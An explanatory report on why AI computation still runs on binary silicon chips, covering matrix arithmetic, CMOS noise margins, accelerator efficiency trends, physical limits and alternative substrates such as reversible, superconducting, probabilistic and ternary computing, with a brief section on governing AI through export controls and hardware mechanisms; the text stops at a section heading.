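# Why AI still runs on binary chips, and how governing AI through its hardware has fared

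## What does AI hardware do, and why is it binary?

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI, consist largely of large tables of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network, running it over huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights a little after each batch. Running the finished network is called inference. Both stages spend most of their arithmetic on multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), and both run almost entirely on silicon chips that represent every number in binary, as a string of zeros and ones. Engineers have proposed other physical means of computing, or substrates, for decades, including light, analog currents and three-valued logic, but none has displaced binary silicon. Because AI depends heavily on one kind of chip, governments have tried to govern it through its hardware.

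### Matrix multiplication

A layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers (a vector) and computes weighted sums of them. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose weight matrix has the rows (2, −1) and (3, 4), and give it the input (5, 2). For the first output, the chip starts a running sum at zero and works along the first row:

- 0 + 2 × 5 = 10
- 10 + (−1) × 2 = 8

For the second output it does the same with the second row:

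- 0 + 3 × 5 = 15
- 15 + 4 × 2 = 23

The output is (8, 23). Each line is one multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum. The example takes four of them, one per weight. Engineers count each multiply-accumulate as two floating-point operations (FLOP), one multiplication and one addition. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs takes 67 million multiply-accumulates, or 134 million FLOP, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that passes through it. *bitSMM* (2026), a design for a matrix chip, puts the original Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network, at about 110 billion multiply-accumulates.

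Matrix multiplication suits specialised hardware because it does a lot of arithmetic on few numbers. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes about two billion operations on two million inputs, so the chip can use each number a thousand times once it has fetched it. Between multiplications, a network also runs steps such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. These steps need little arithmetic but can delay the rest of the computation. In measurements on commercial inference chips, *Mutable Inference* (2026) found that a matrix unit was active for only 27% of a layer's running time because it had to wait for other units to finish.

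### Why two voltages

Chips compute with physical quantities, which drift. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), an undergraduate lecture, begins with a system that represents the brightness of a point in a picture without bits, as a voltage anywhere between 0 and 1 volt. The voltage passes through a row of blocks that either copy it or invert it (turning V into 1 − V). Every real block adds a small error. The next block can't detect that error, because the slightly wrong voltage is also the right voltage for a slightly different picture, so it passes the error on and adds its own. If each block shifts the voltage by a thousandth of a volt, up or down at random, the typical error is about 0.03 volts after a thousand blocks. After a million blocks it is as large as the whole 1-volt range, and a current AI chip performs around a quadrillion operations a second.

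Digital circuits avoid this by using only two values and restoring the signal to one of them at every step. The simplest such circuit is the inverter, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. In CMOS, the circuit technology of almost all modern chips, an inverter consists of two transistors of opposite kinds, each acting as a switch. One connects the output to ground (0 volts) when the input is high, and the other connects it to the power supply when the input is low.

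Suppose the supply is 1 volt. When the input is 0 volts, the ground switch is open and the supply switch is closed, so the output rises to 1 volt. An input of 0.1 volts leaves both switches as they were, so the output is still 1 volt. The 0.1-volt error doesn't reach the output because the output voltage comes from the power supply, and the input only sets which switch conducts. Near the middle of the input range both switches conduct, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *CMOS Technology* (2017) explains that a small change in the input there produces a large change in the output.

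The noise margin is the amount of interference a signal can pick up on its way to the next circuit and still count as the same bit. Designers set the highest voltage a circuit may send as a 0 and a higher voltage up to which the next circuit must still accept a 0. The gap between the two is the noise margin for a 0. The margin for a 1 is the gap between the lowest voltage a circuit may send as a 1 and the lowest the next circuit must accept. In the MIT lecture's example, an inverter sends a 0 at no more than 0.5 volts and accepts one up to 1 volt. It sends a 1 at no less than 3.5 volts and accepts one down to 3 volts, so both margins are 0.5 volts.

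Suppose a 0 leaves one inverter at 0.5 volts and picks up 0.4 volts of interference. The next inverter receives 0.9 volts, which still counts as a 0, and sends out a 1 of at least 3.5 volts. If interference then lowers that by 0.4 volts, the following inverter receives at least 3.1 volts, which still counts as a 1, and sends out a 0 of at most 0.5 volts. The signal is back to 0.5 volts or less after two disturbances, and it would be after a billion, as long as none of them exceeds the margin.

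The margin depends on gain, which is how steeply the output changes in the middle of the range. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Digital Circuits (II)* (2009) approximates the margin as 0.5 − 0.5/gain for a symmetrical inverter on a 1-volt supply, which gives 0.25 volts at a gain of 2 and 0.45 volts at a gain of 10. Resistors and other linear parts cannot provide this restoring effect on their own, so any competing hardware needs a device that can, or a way to tolerate the errors.

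With more than two voltage levels, each wire could carry more information, but the levels would be closer together. To carry an 8-bit number on one wire, a circuit has to distinguish 256 voltages, which are about 4 thousandths of a volt apart over a 1-volt range. Binary uses eight wires and keeps the full volt between 0 and 1 on each.

A second advantage of CMOS is that one of the two switches is open in either resting state, so no current runs from supply to ground except a little that leaks through the transistors. Designers build other logic gates on the same pattern, with one set of switches to the supply and an opposite set to ground, and combine many gates into a multiply-accumulate unit.

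### Number formats

A number format defines what a row of bits stands for. INT8, an 8-bit integer format, can represent 256 evenly spaced values. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. FP32 uses 32 bits. BF16 uses 16, keeping FP32's exponent, and therefore its range, but dropping most of the digits. In a 2025 talk, Google engineer Norm Jouppi counted BF16 among the key features of the company's chips, mainly because models trained in it gave the same results on other companies' hardware.

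Neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers better than most programs do, since each output sums thousands of products and the rounding errors partly cancel. Using fewer bits saves memory and speeds up arithmetic. A model with 70 billion weights occupies 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits. Google's TPU v5e chip performs 197 trillion operations a second in 16-bit BF16 and 394 trillion in 8-bit INT8.

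The numbers that flow through the network are harder to round to INT8 than the weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that in large models a few of these numbers are about a hundred times larger than the rest. An INT8 scale has 127 steps on the positive side. If it has to reach 100, each step is about 0.8, and an ordinary value near 1 gets a single step. Several methods work around this, for example by handling the outliers separately at higher precision. Rounding is at least repeatable, whereas noise in an analog circuit differs from one run to the next.

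### GPUs and TPUs

An accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Nvidia dominates the GPU market. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

The core of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of multiply-accumulate units that each hold one weight. Inputs move across the grid and running sums move down it. In the two-by-two example, one column holds the weights 2 and −1. The first unit multiplies the input 5 by 2 and passes 10 down to the second, which multiplies the input 2 by −1, adds the 10, and outputs 8. Numbers travel only between neighbouring units, so the chip doesn't need to write the running sums back to memory. The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256, or 65,536 units (*Tools and Methodologies for System-Level Design*, 2025).

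A GPU spreads its arithmetic over many small processors that can run separate tasks. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), a blogger's summary of a chapter from Google DeepMind's textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, counts 528 independent vector units (circuits that apply one instruction to many numbers at once) in Nvidia's H100 and 8 in Google's TPU v5p. Having many small units makes a GPU more flexible but makes its top speed harder to reach. The chips also connect to each other differently. According to *How to Think About TPUs*, another chapter of the textbook, each TPU connects to its four or six nearest neighbours, which is cheap and scales to thousands of chips, while in groups of up to 256 H100s, each GPU can connect to all the others.

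They have a lot in common underneath, as the figures Patel and Singh collect for three chips show. The speeds are for BF16.

| Chip | Type | High-bandwidth memory | Memory speed | Arithmetic speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | GPU | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 990 trillion FLOP/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia B200 | GPU | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 2,250 trillion FLOP/s | 1,000 W |
| Google Ironwood | TPU | 192 GB | 7.37 TB/s | 2,307 trillion FLOP/s | about 600 W |

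All three use binary CMOS and rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the hardware reads every weight. For a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits, a B200 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and about 0.06 milliseconds for the arithmetic. Operators therefore process many users' requests together so that they share one reading of the weights, but the hardware must still read each conversation's own stored data. Patel and Singh conclude that memory, not arithmetic, is the decisive constraint on running language models. Moving data also takes far more energy than calculating with it.

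The chips also come from the same few advanced factories. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name such as "3 nm". Smaller numbers mean denser and more efficient transistors, although they no longer measure any part of one. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes Nvidia's Rubin GPU on a 3-nanometre-class process, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. It apparently also makes the processor part of Google's latest TPUs at 2 nanometres, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

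A TPU is a new architecture, meaning a new arrangement of parts, on the same substrate as a GPU. Much of what companies announce as new AI hardware is also a new architecture on the same substrate. In April 2026, for example, Google split its TPU into one chip for training and one for inference, and gave the inference chip 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as before. Even in-memory computing, which does the arithmetic inside the memory array that holds the numbers, can use binary CMOS. *TADA* (2026) describes a digital version that computes exact integer results. An analog version, which adds up currents, changes the substrate.

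### Measuring a chip

FLOP measures work, and FLOP per second measures speed. Vendors often double the advertised speed by assuming that half the numbers are zero and can be skipped. Chips don't reach even the undoubled peak in practice. The *All About Rooflines* chapter of *How To Scale Your Model* puts real-world speed at 80–85% of peak for recent Nvidia chips and close to 95% for TPUs, though it comes from Google, which makes TPUs.

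TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second per watt, measures energy efficiency. It also depends on the number format. At 600 watts, Ironwood does 2,307 trillion operations per second in BF16, or 3.8 TOPS/W. In FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, it does 4,614 trillion, or 7.7 TOPS/W. A TOPS/W figure without a bit length is close to useless for comparing chips. US export rules account for the format by multiplying speed by bit length to get a chip's total processing performance. Ironwood scores 36,912 in both formats (2,307 × 16 or 4,614 × 8).

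### Other substrates

Ternary logic uses three voltage levels where binary uses two. Analog computing represents a number as the size of a current or charge and adds numbers by combining those currents or charges, but it needs converters to exchange numbers with digital parts. Optical computing carries numbers in the brightness or phase of light. Neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, chips pass short pulses between artificial neurons and compute only when a pulse arrives. Many of them are built from ordinary binary CMOS. Probabilistic computing uses devices that flip at random between 0 and 1 with adjustable odds. Reversible computing avoids erasing information, so that a circuit can recover energy that an ordinary gate turns into heat. Superconducting computing uses circuits cold enough to lose their electrical resistance.

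### Governing AI through hardware

Training a large model takes so much arithmetic that developers cannot easily do it without large numbers of advanced chips. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 × weights × tokens operations. Each token takes about two operations per weight to pass through the network and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single H100 running constantly at full rated speed would need about 200 years. Chips in such quantities are expensive, come from few factories and are hard to hide, which makes them an obvious place to apply rules.

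The United States requires sellers to get a licence to export accelerators above certain performance levels to China and some other countries. The main measure is total processing performance.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in FLOP, above which a law gives a model's developer duties such as testing the model or reporting incidents. The developer can estimate before training whether the law will apply, because it already knows the number of weights and tokens.

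Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in a chip or its firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its basic operation. They report on, prove or limit how someone uses the chip. Their building blocks include attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or state, and location verification, a check that the chip is where its seller or licence says it is. Unlike a sales restriction, such a function could keep working after a smuggler has resold the chip, if the new owner cannot alter the firmware or the circuit.

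## How far ahead are binary chips, and how much can they still improve?

Binary silicon has had about sixty years of refinement and is still improving. Leading AI chips do roughly 40% more arithmetic per joule each year (a joule is one watt for one second), and by one estimate their efficiency could rise perhaps another 75-fold before ordinary transistors reach physical limits. A rival therefore has to beat the binary chips on sale when it is ready, and those will be several times better than the ones its designers first compared it with.

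### Moore, Dennard and Koomey

Moore's law is the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Processors had 4,000 to 8,000 transistors in the 1970s and more than 10 billion in 2020 (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026, *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*). Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion.

The extra transistors were usable because each one also took less power. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out why. Switching a transistor takes an energy of about CV², where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and V is the supply voltage. Suppose a new generation shrinks every dimension to 70% and lowers the voltage to 70% as well:

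- Capacitance falls to 70% and V² to 49%, so each switch takes 34% of the energy.
- Each transistor can switch 1.43 times as often.
- Twice as many transistors (2.04 times) fit in the same area.

The heat from each square millimetre changes by a factor of 0.34 (energy per switch) × 1.43 (switching speed) × 2.04 (transistors per square millimetre), which is about 1. For three decades, each generation brought more and faster transistors with no extra heat to remove.

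This ended in the mid-2000s because the voltage stopped falling. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off. If designers lower the supply voltage, they must also lower the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on, or it will switch slowly. At room temperature, every 60 millivolts off the threshold lets about ten times as much current leak through. Supply voltages have settled at around 0.7 volts. Without the voltage cut, the same shrink reduces the energy per switch only to 70%, and the heat per square millimetre doubles if the clock speeds up as before. Clock speeds therefore stopped rising. Katti and colleagues note that they went from a few megahertz to 3–4 gigahertz by the early 2000s and have barely changed since. Manufacturers used the additional transistors to build many processors that work side by side, which happens to suit matrix multiplication very well.

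Engineers eliminated part of the leakage by changing the transistor's shape. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that 80 billion transistors of the older flat type would leak 520 watts, most of an H100's 700-watt budget. By the same calculation, fin-shaped transistors, which became common in the 2010s and give the gate better control of the current, would leak about a hundredth of a watt.

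Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes how the energy efficiency of computing has improved. From 1946 to 2009, the number of computations per unit of energy doubled every 1.57 years, which adds up to 40 doublings, or about a trillionfold increase. Katti and colleagues report that the energy used per operation fell from about 100 joules in the 1940s to picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in recent accelerators, a drop of more than 12 orders of magnitude. Progress has slowed since Dennard scaling broke down. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years after 2000.

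### A moving target

For AI chips in particular, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the doubling time for energy efficiency at two years. Epoch's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, also gives 40% a year but lists a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be only 29% a year. The table in the previous section includes chips with gains close to each rate. At rated speed, the H100, from 2022, does 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does 2.25 trillion, a gain of 26% a year. Google's Ironwood, from 2025, does about 3.8 trillion, a gain of 40% a year over the H100.

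Suppose a laboratory demonstrates a chip ten times as efficient as the best binary chip, but needs six years to turn it into a product. If binary chips become 40% more efficient each year, the new chip will be about 1.3 times as efficient as the best binary chip at launch (10/1.4⁶).

| Yearly gain of binary chips | What is left of a tenfold lead after six years | Years until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
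| 29% (doubling every 2.7 years) | 2.1 times | 9.0 |
| 40% (doubling every 2.1 years) | 1.3 times | 6.8 |
| 56% (Koomey's 1.57 years) | 0.7 times | 5.2 |

If binary chips improve by 40% a year, a new design with a hundredfold lead would stay ahead for nearly fourteen years. This assumes that the new design doesn't improve during development, which is too pessimistic for one that can move to newer factories as binary chips do. The assumption is about right for a device that depends on its own manufacturing process or doesn't get better as it shrinks.

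Binary chips' performance per dollar is improving a little faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that it has risen 49% a year for AI chips since 2023. At that rate, a rival chip that starts with a tenfold advantage and does not improve would fall slightly behind after six years, with 0.9 times the performance per dollar. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, took over.

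Vendors quote far larger gains. Axios reports that Blackwell delivers up to 50 times the performance per watt of the H100's generation, and that its successor, Rubin, should deliver up to ten times more than Blackwell. On 16-bit arithmetic, the B200, a Blackwell chip, improves on the H100 by a factor of 1.6. The larger figures presumably describe whole racks on favourable workloads, where memory, networking and number formats improved together. A company with a new kind of chip will still have to compete with those figures, because its customers buy whole systems.

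Some of the past gains in binary chips came from using lower-precision numbers. Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI judges that most of the easy savings from this were gone by 2025. For binary chips to keep improving at the same pace, most of the gains will have to come from transistors, wiring and layout.

### Where a chip spends its energy

Ho and colleagues collect typical figures for the energy that current processors use. The figures are in femtojoules (fJ), or thousandths of a picojoule, and are rough because energy use varies with the hardware and the task.

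| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 fJ |
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | about 150 fJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 fJ |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5,000 fJ |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1,000–10,000 fJ |

The arithmetic row gives the energy per 16-bit operation, while the rows for moving data give the energy per bit. Fetching a 16-bit weight from memory therefore takes about 80,000 fJ, over 500 times the energy of the multiplication that uses it. If the chip uses the weight a thousand times, as when it multiplies two matrices with a thousand rows each, the fetch adds 80 fJ to each operation. But when a language model writes one token for one user, the chip uses each weight only once, so better arithmetic saves almost no energy.

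The kilometres of wire in a modern chip use a lot of energy because wires have not improved the way transistors have. A wire's capacitance per centimetre hardly depends on how thin it is, and Ho and colleagues find that it stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022.

Even the arithmetic takes far more energy than switching a single transistor. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, calculate that one state-of-the-art transistor takes 30 to 50 attojoules (thousandths of a femtojoule) to switch. A digital multiply-accumulate takes 100 to 5,000 femtojoules in logic alone, because it involves thousands of transistors and the wires between them. Better transistors would reduce that energy, but so would circuits that need fewer of them, which many of the alternative substrates try to provide.

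### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. For example, a bit can be stored as a single gas particle in a box of volume V with a divider in the middle, where the bit is 0 if the particle is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right. Resetting the bit to 0, whatever it was before, means confining the particle to the left half, for instance by removing the divider and pushing in a piston from the right.

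A single particle at temperature T presses on the piston with a pressure of kT/v when the volume is v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The work needed is the pressure added up over the change in volume:

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V = kT ln V − kT ln(V/2) = kT ln 2

The particle is no hotter at the end than at the start, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 20°C, or 293 kelvin, the heat is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 293 × 0.693, or 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

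Ordinary logic constantly erases bits. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. In *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, Demaine, Lynch and colleagues (2016) count each AND operation as losing one bit, because it maps four possible inputs to two possible outputs. They estimate that processors would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years if efficiency kept improving at Koomey's rate, depending on how many bits each computation discards.

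Transistors now use 30–50 aJ per switch, more than 10,000 times the kT ln 2 limit. Chips could not run at that limit, because heat jostles the electrons and can push a switch over its energy barrier by accident. In the simplest model, the chance of this is e^(−E/kT) for a barrier of height E, which is one half when the barrier is kT ln 2. The transistors in an H100 switch roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁹ times a second in total, if a tenth of them switch in each clock cycle. Barriers of 40 kT would then allow about 60 errors a second, while barriers of 100 kT would allow none in the lifetime of the universe. Mamaluy and colleagues therefore put the practical floor for reliable logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 aJ, roughly a hundredth of what a transistor uses now. Chips that run neural networks could in principle go lower, because neural networks tolerate some errors.

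### How much room CMOS has left

Ho and colleagues tried to work out the best efficiency that ordinary CMOS could ever reach. They took 4-bit arithmetic, the cheapest kind in common use, and added up two costs:

Energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

The estimate uses a range for each quantity. The energy per switch runs from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, the lower end being about ten times Landauer's limit. A 4-bit multiplier alone has around 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation. Real chips also need control circuits, so the range is 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, with the same number of wires to charge. Wire lengths run from 12.5 to 190 nanometres per transistor, and the voltage from 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

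The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale is about 52 aJ for the switches and 55 aJ for the wires. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges many times. Because a high value for either energy dominates the sum, their central estimate is 210 aJ, about twice the sum of the two midpoints. That is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. A multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divide by 16 to get a ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's figure.

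Three years of new chips have used up part of that.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per joule | Distance to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 207-fold |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 2.25 trillion | about 130-fold |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | 3.8 trillion | about 76-fold |

If energy efficiency improves 40% a year, Ironwood's successors would reach the ceiling in about 13 years, around 2038. The estimate of the ceiling has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, and one standard deviation either way puts the date between 2033 and 2043. In 8-bit arithmetic, the gap to the ceiling is about 150-fold, because the calculation assumes that halving the bits cuts the energy per operation to a quarter, while on Ironwood it cuts it only in half.

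The ceiling applies only to arithmetic. Ho and colleagues count the short wires inside the arithmetic unit but not the energy of moving data to and from memory, so a whole system could run out of improvements sooner. Katti and colleagues suggest there is less room left, putting the floor for CMOS at about 100 fJ per operation and citing Ho and colleagues among their sources. But the ceiling in Ho and colleagues' paper corresponds to 3.4 fJ for a 16-bit operation, and Ironwood already does 8-bit operations for about 130 fJ at its rated speed. A floor of 100 fJ would mean that progress is nearly over, and there is no sign of that.

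The calculation excludes analog, optical and in-memory computing and reversible logic, all of which could in principle go below the floor.

### Reversible logic

When an ordinary circuit charges a transistor's gate to voltage V, the power supply delivers an energy of CV², where C is the gate's capacitance. Half of it turns into heat in the switch, and the other half turns into heat when the circuit later drains the gate to ground. Both losses shrink if the voltage rises and falls gradually, a technique called adiabatic switching. For a ramp lasting a time t, the loss each way is about CV² × RC/t, where R is the resistance of the switch. A ramp 20 times as long as RC therefore loses about 5% of CV² each way, compared with 50% for abrupt switching. Because the circuit runs more slowly, a buyer needs more chips to do the same work in the same time.

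To recover the charge, the circuit must also keep the inputs that determined which gates hold some. Reversible gates preserve that information. A Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs, and flips the third bit only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which pass through unchanged. Applying the gate again undoes the operation.

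Michael Frank and Tom Knight built general-purpose processors out of adiabatic circuits at MIT in the 1990s. They proved that such a machine can work, but did not compare it with a commercial processor at commercial speed. Commercial chips have used the idea in one part, the clock network. From 2012, AMD's Piledriver processors distributed the clock signal with a circuit that recycles its charge. Demaine and colleagues say this saved 24% of the processor's energy, but that looks more like the saving for the clock network alone, since no other part recycled charge.

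The other obstacle is that known methods for making any program reversible need either much more memory or much more time, and a program that accumulates old values eventually has to erase them. Some algorithms do much better. Demaine and colleagues describe a partly reversible version of a matrix method for finding shortest paths in a network. For a network of 1,000 points, it erases about a thousand times fewer bits than the usual version, with no more than a constant factor of extra time and memory. This is encouraging for AI, which also consists mostly of matrix multiplication, but the result is theoretical and counts only the minimum energy that Landauer's principle requires for erasing bits. Today's chips lose over 10,000 times more than that per switch for other reasons.

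### Superconducting circuits

Superconducting circuits operate within a few degrees of absolute zero. Their switch is the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a very thin insulating layer, which switches in a few trillionths of a second. Each switch uses an energy of roughly the junction's operating current times a physical constant called the flux quantum. For a tenth of a milliamp, that is 10⁻⁴ × 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, or 0.2 aJ, about 200 times less than a transistor uses.

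Cooling uses up most of this advantage. Thermodynamics requires at least 72 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature, and real cooling plants need several hundred. At 300 joules, the 0.2 aJ becomes 60 aJ with cooling included, no better than the transistor's 30–50 aJ. Superconducting wires could still save energy overall, because they carry signals with almost no loss and ordinary chips use so much energy on wires.

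IBM began working on Josephson computers in the late 1960s and tried to build a mainframe from them. It made working logic circuits but struggled to make a fast enough memory chip. Fixing the memory would have delayed the machine by about two years, and IBM's managers expected silicon to have closed much of the gap by then, so they ended the programme in 1983. Dennard scaling still held at the time, so silicon was improving faster than it is today.

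Research groups have continued on a smaller scale. In 2020 engineers at Yokohama National University presented a 4-bit processor with over 20,000 junctions that combines superconducting and adiabatic switching. They estimated that, even after allowing for cooling, it uses about 80 times less energy than comparable 7-nanometre transistors would. They did not compare it with an AI accelerator running a real workload. The main shortfall is still memory, because nobody has built superconducting memory on anything like the scale of the 192 gigabytes beside a B200's processor.

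### Probabilistic and thermodynamic chips

Some calculations need random numbers. A digital chip takes many reliable operations to produce them, while a probabilistic chip gets them from noise. The basic element of a probabilistic chip is the p-bit, a circuit that keeps flipping between two states with odds that depend on its neighbours. If the combined pull of the neighbours is zero, the odds are even. If the pull is 1 on the usual scale, the p-bit is in the upper state (1 + tanh 1)/2 = 88% of the time. A large network of p-bits visits its low-energy arrangements most often, which makes it useful for optimisation and for models that generate data by sampling.

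The largest p-bit machine so far is built from ordinary digital chips. In *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026), Aadit, Zhang and colleagues spread a million p-bits over 18 field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose wiring the user can reconfigure, and reached a trillion updates a second. They tested it on spin glasses, standard hard physics problems about arranging many interacting magnets. The solutions improved with running time almost exactly as they did on an Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation GPU from 2022. Measured results for a complete system are rare in this field. If such a machine used a fifth of that GPU's energy, binary chips improving by 40% a year from 2022 would match it by about 2027, though a custom chip should do much better than reconfigurable ones.

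Extropic, an American start-up, claims far more than a fivefold saving. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025), its researchers report that a probabilistic computer could match a GPU at generating small images with about 10,000 times less energy. The proposed chip starts from random dots and removes the noise in several steps, each on a grid of 70 by 70 cells. The estimate for one image is:

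8 steps × 250 updates × 4,900 cells × 2 fJ = about 20 billionths of a joule

The company built and measured the random-number circuit in each cell. The 2 fJ figure comes from a model that adds calculated energy for biasing, clocking and communication, and the image quality comes from simulating the chip on a GPU. The GPU's energy use is also calculated, from the number of operations and the manufacturer's rated efficiency, which makes the GPU look more efficient than it is in practice. The test images were black-and-white pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST data set, a very easy task by current standards.

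Jelinčič and colleagues say that reducing data to black and white won't work in general, and that probabilistic chips should work alongside ordinary processors. They tested this on small colour photographs, using a conventional network to translate between pictures and p-bits. The hybrid system needed a generating network about a tenth the size of a purely conventional one to reach the same quality. If energy use scales with network size, the whole system can't use much less than a tenth of the energy of a conventional one, however little the p-bits use. They also see the steady improvement of GPUs as an obstacle, since performance per joule doubles every few years.

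Extropic has since finished designing a larger chip, the Z1. In *From One to One Billion* (2026) the company lists 269,568 p-bits, a sampling rate above 50 megahertz and power below one watt, with early access in 2027, but gives no measurements. If each p-bit updates at that rate, those limits allow up to 74 fJ per update, compared with 2 fJ in the model. Even 74 fJ would be far below the energy a GPU uses to generate a random number. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) measured 3.56 billion random samples per joule on an Nvidia A100, or about 280,000 fJ each. In July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million.

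Normal Computing, another American start-up, works with continuous quantities instead of two-state p-bits. Its first prototype was a circuit board with eight coupled electrical oscillators whose voltages fluctuate at random. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) compares a scaled-up version with an Nvidia RTX A6000 GPU at drawing sets of correlated random numbers. The GPU's time grows with the cube of the size of the set and the circuit's with the square, so the circuit should be faster for sets of more than about 3,000 numbers. The paper adds that only larger hardware can prove this. According to the essay *We wouldn't build a GPU today*, the company completed the design of its first chip, CN101, in August 2025. The essay is sympathetic to such hardware but calls both companies' claims of up to 1,000-fold savings "more like goals" and notes that no independent benchmark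 exists.

Thermodynamic hardware also has limits. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026), co-written by a Normal Computing researcher, derives lower bounds that link the energy a sampler dissipates, the time it takes and the accuracy of its result.

The larger problem is that today's language models use very few random numbers, typically one for each token they write. For a model with 70 billion weights, a B200 uses at least 0.06 joules on arithmetic per token, about 200 million times the energy of the random draw. Probabilistic chips can save a lot of energy only if developers switch to models that use most of their computation for sampling.

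### Quantum computers

Quantum computers, sometimes mentioned as successors to AI chips, are good at different problems. They could greatly speed up tasks with a suitable mathematical structure, such as simulating molecules or factoring large numbers. Running a neural network means multiplying billions of ordinary numbers. A quantum computer would first have to load them all, and measuring it at the end gives only one ordinary bit per qubit (its basic unit of information). It also needs conventional processors to correct its errors as it runs.

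Quantum annealers, which are specialised machines for optimisation, work on some of the same problems as probabilistic chips. They have handled puzzles called spin glasses with about 2,700 units, while the machine that Aadit and colleagues built has a million. The group reports that, on the same puzzles, probabilistic computers have matched or beaten the rate at which annealers approach the best solution.

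## Would three-valued logic beat binary?

Three-valued logic probably wouldn't beat binary. A ternary digit, or trit, uses three voltage levels and carries 1.58 times as much information as a bit, but ternary adders and multipliers need well over 1.58 times as many transistors as binary ones. Extra levels do help in memory cells and some data links. Neural networks can also use three-valued weights, but these run well on binary chips.

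### The argument for base three

A larger base needs fewer digits, but each digit has more possible values. The number 19 is 10011 in binary and 201 in ternary (2 × 9 + 0 × 3 + 1). Suppose the cost of the hardware is proportional to the base R times the number of digits. Covering N different numbers takes ln N/ln R digits, so the cost is:

R × ln N/ln R = ln N × (R/ln R)

Since ln N is the same for every base, only R/ln R matters. Its derivative, (ln R − 1)/(ln R)², is zero when ln R = 1, so R/ln R is lowest at R = e, about 2.718. The nearest whole number is 3.

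| Base | R/ln R |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.885 |
| 3 | 2.731 |
| 4 | 2.885 |
| 10 | 4.343 |

By this measure, binary is only 5.66% worse than ternary, and rounding up to whole digits can remove that difference. Hayes (2001) calculates in *Third Base* that the numbers up to a million take 20 bits, for a score of 40 (20 × 2), or 13 trits, for a score of 39 (13 × 3). Ternary is worse at the sizes AI chips use. The 65,536 values of a 16-bit number need 11 trits, which score 33 against binary's 32, and the 256 values of an 8-bit number need 6 trits, which score 18 against 16. A ternary computer would use sizes that suit it better, but the gain could not exceed a few percent.

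Hayes also points out that the whole argument depends on an untested assumption, that base times digits is a fair measure of hardware cost.

### The cost of telling three levels apart

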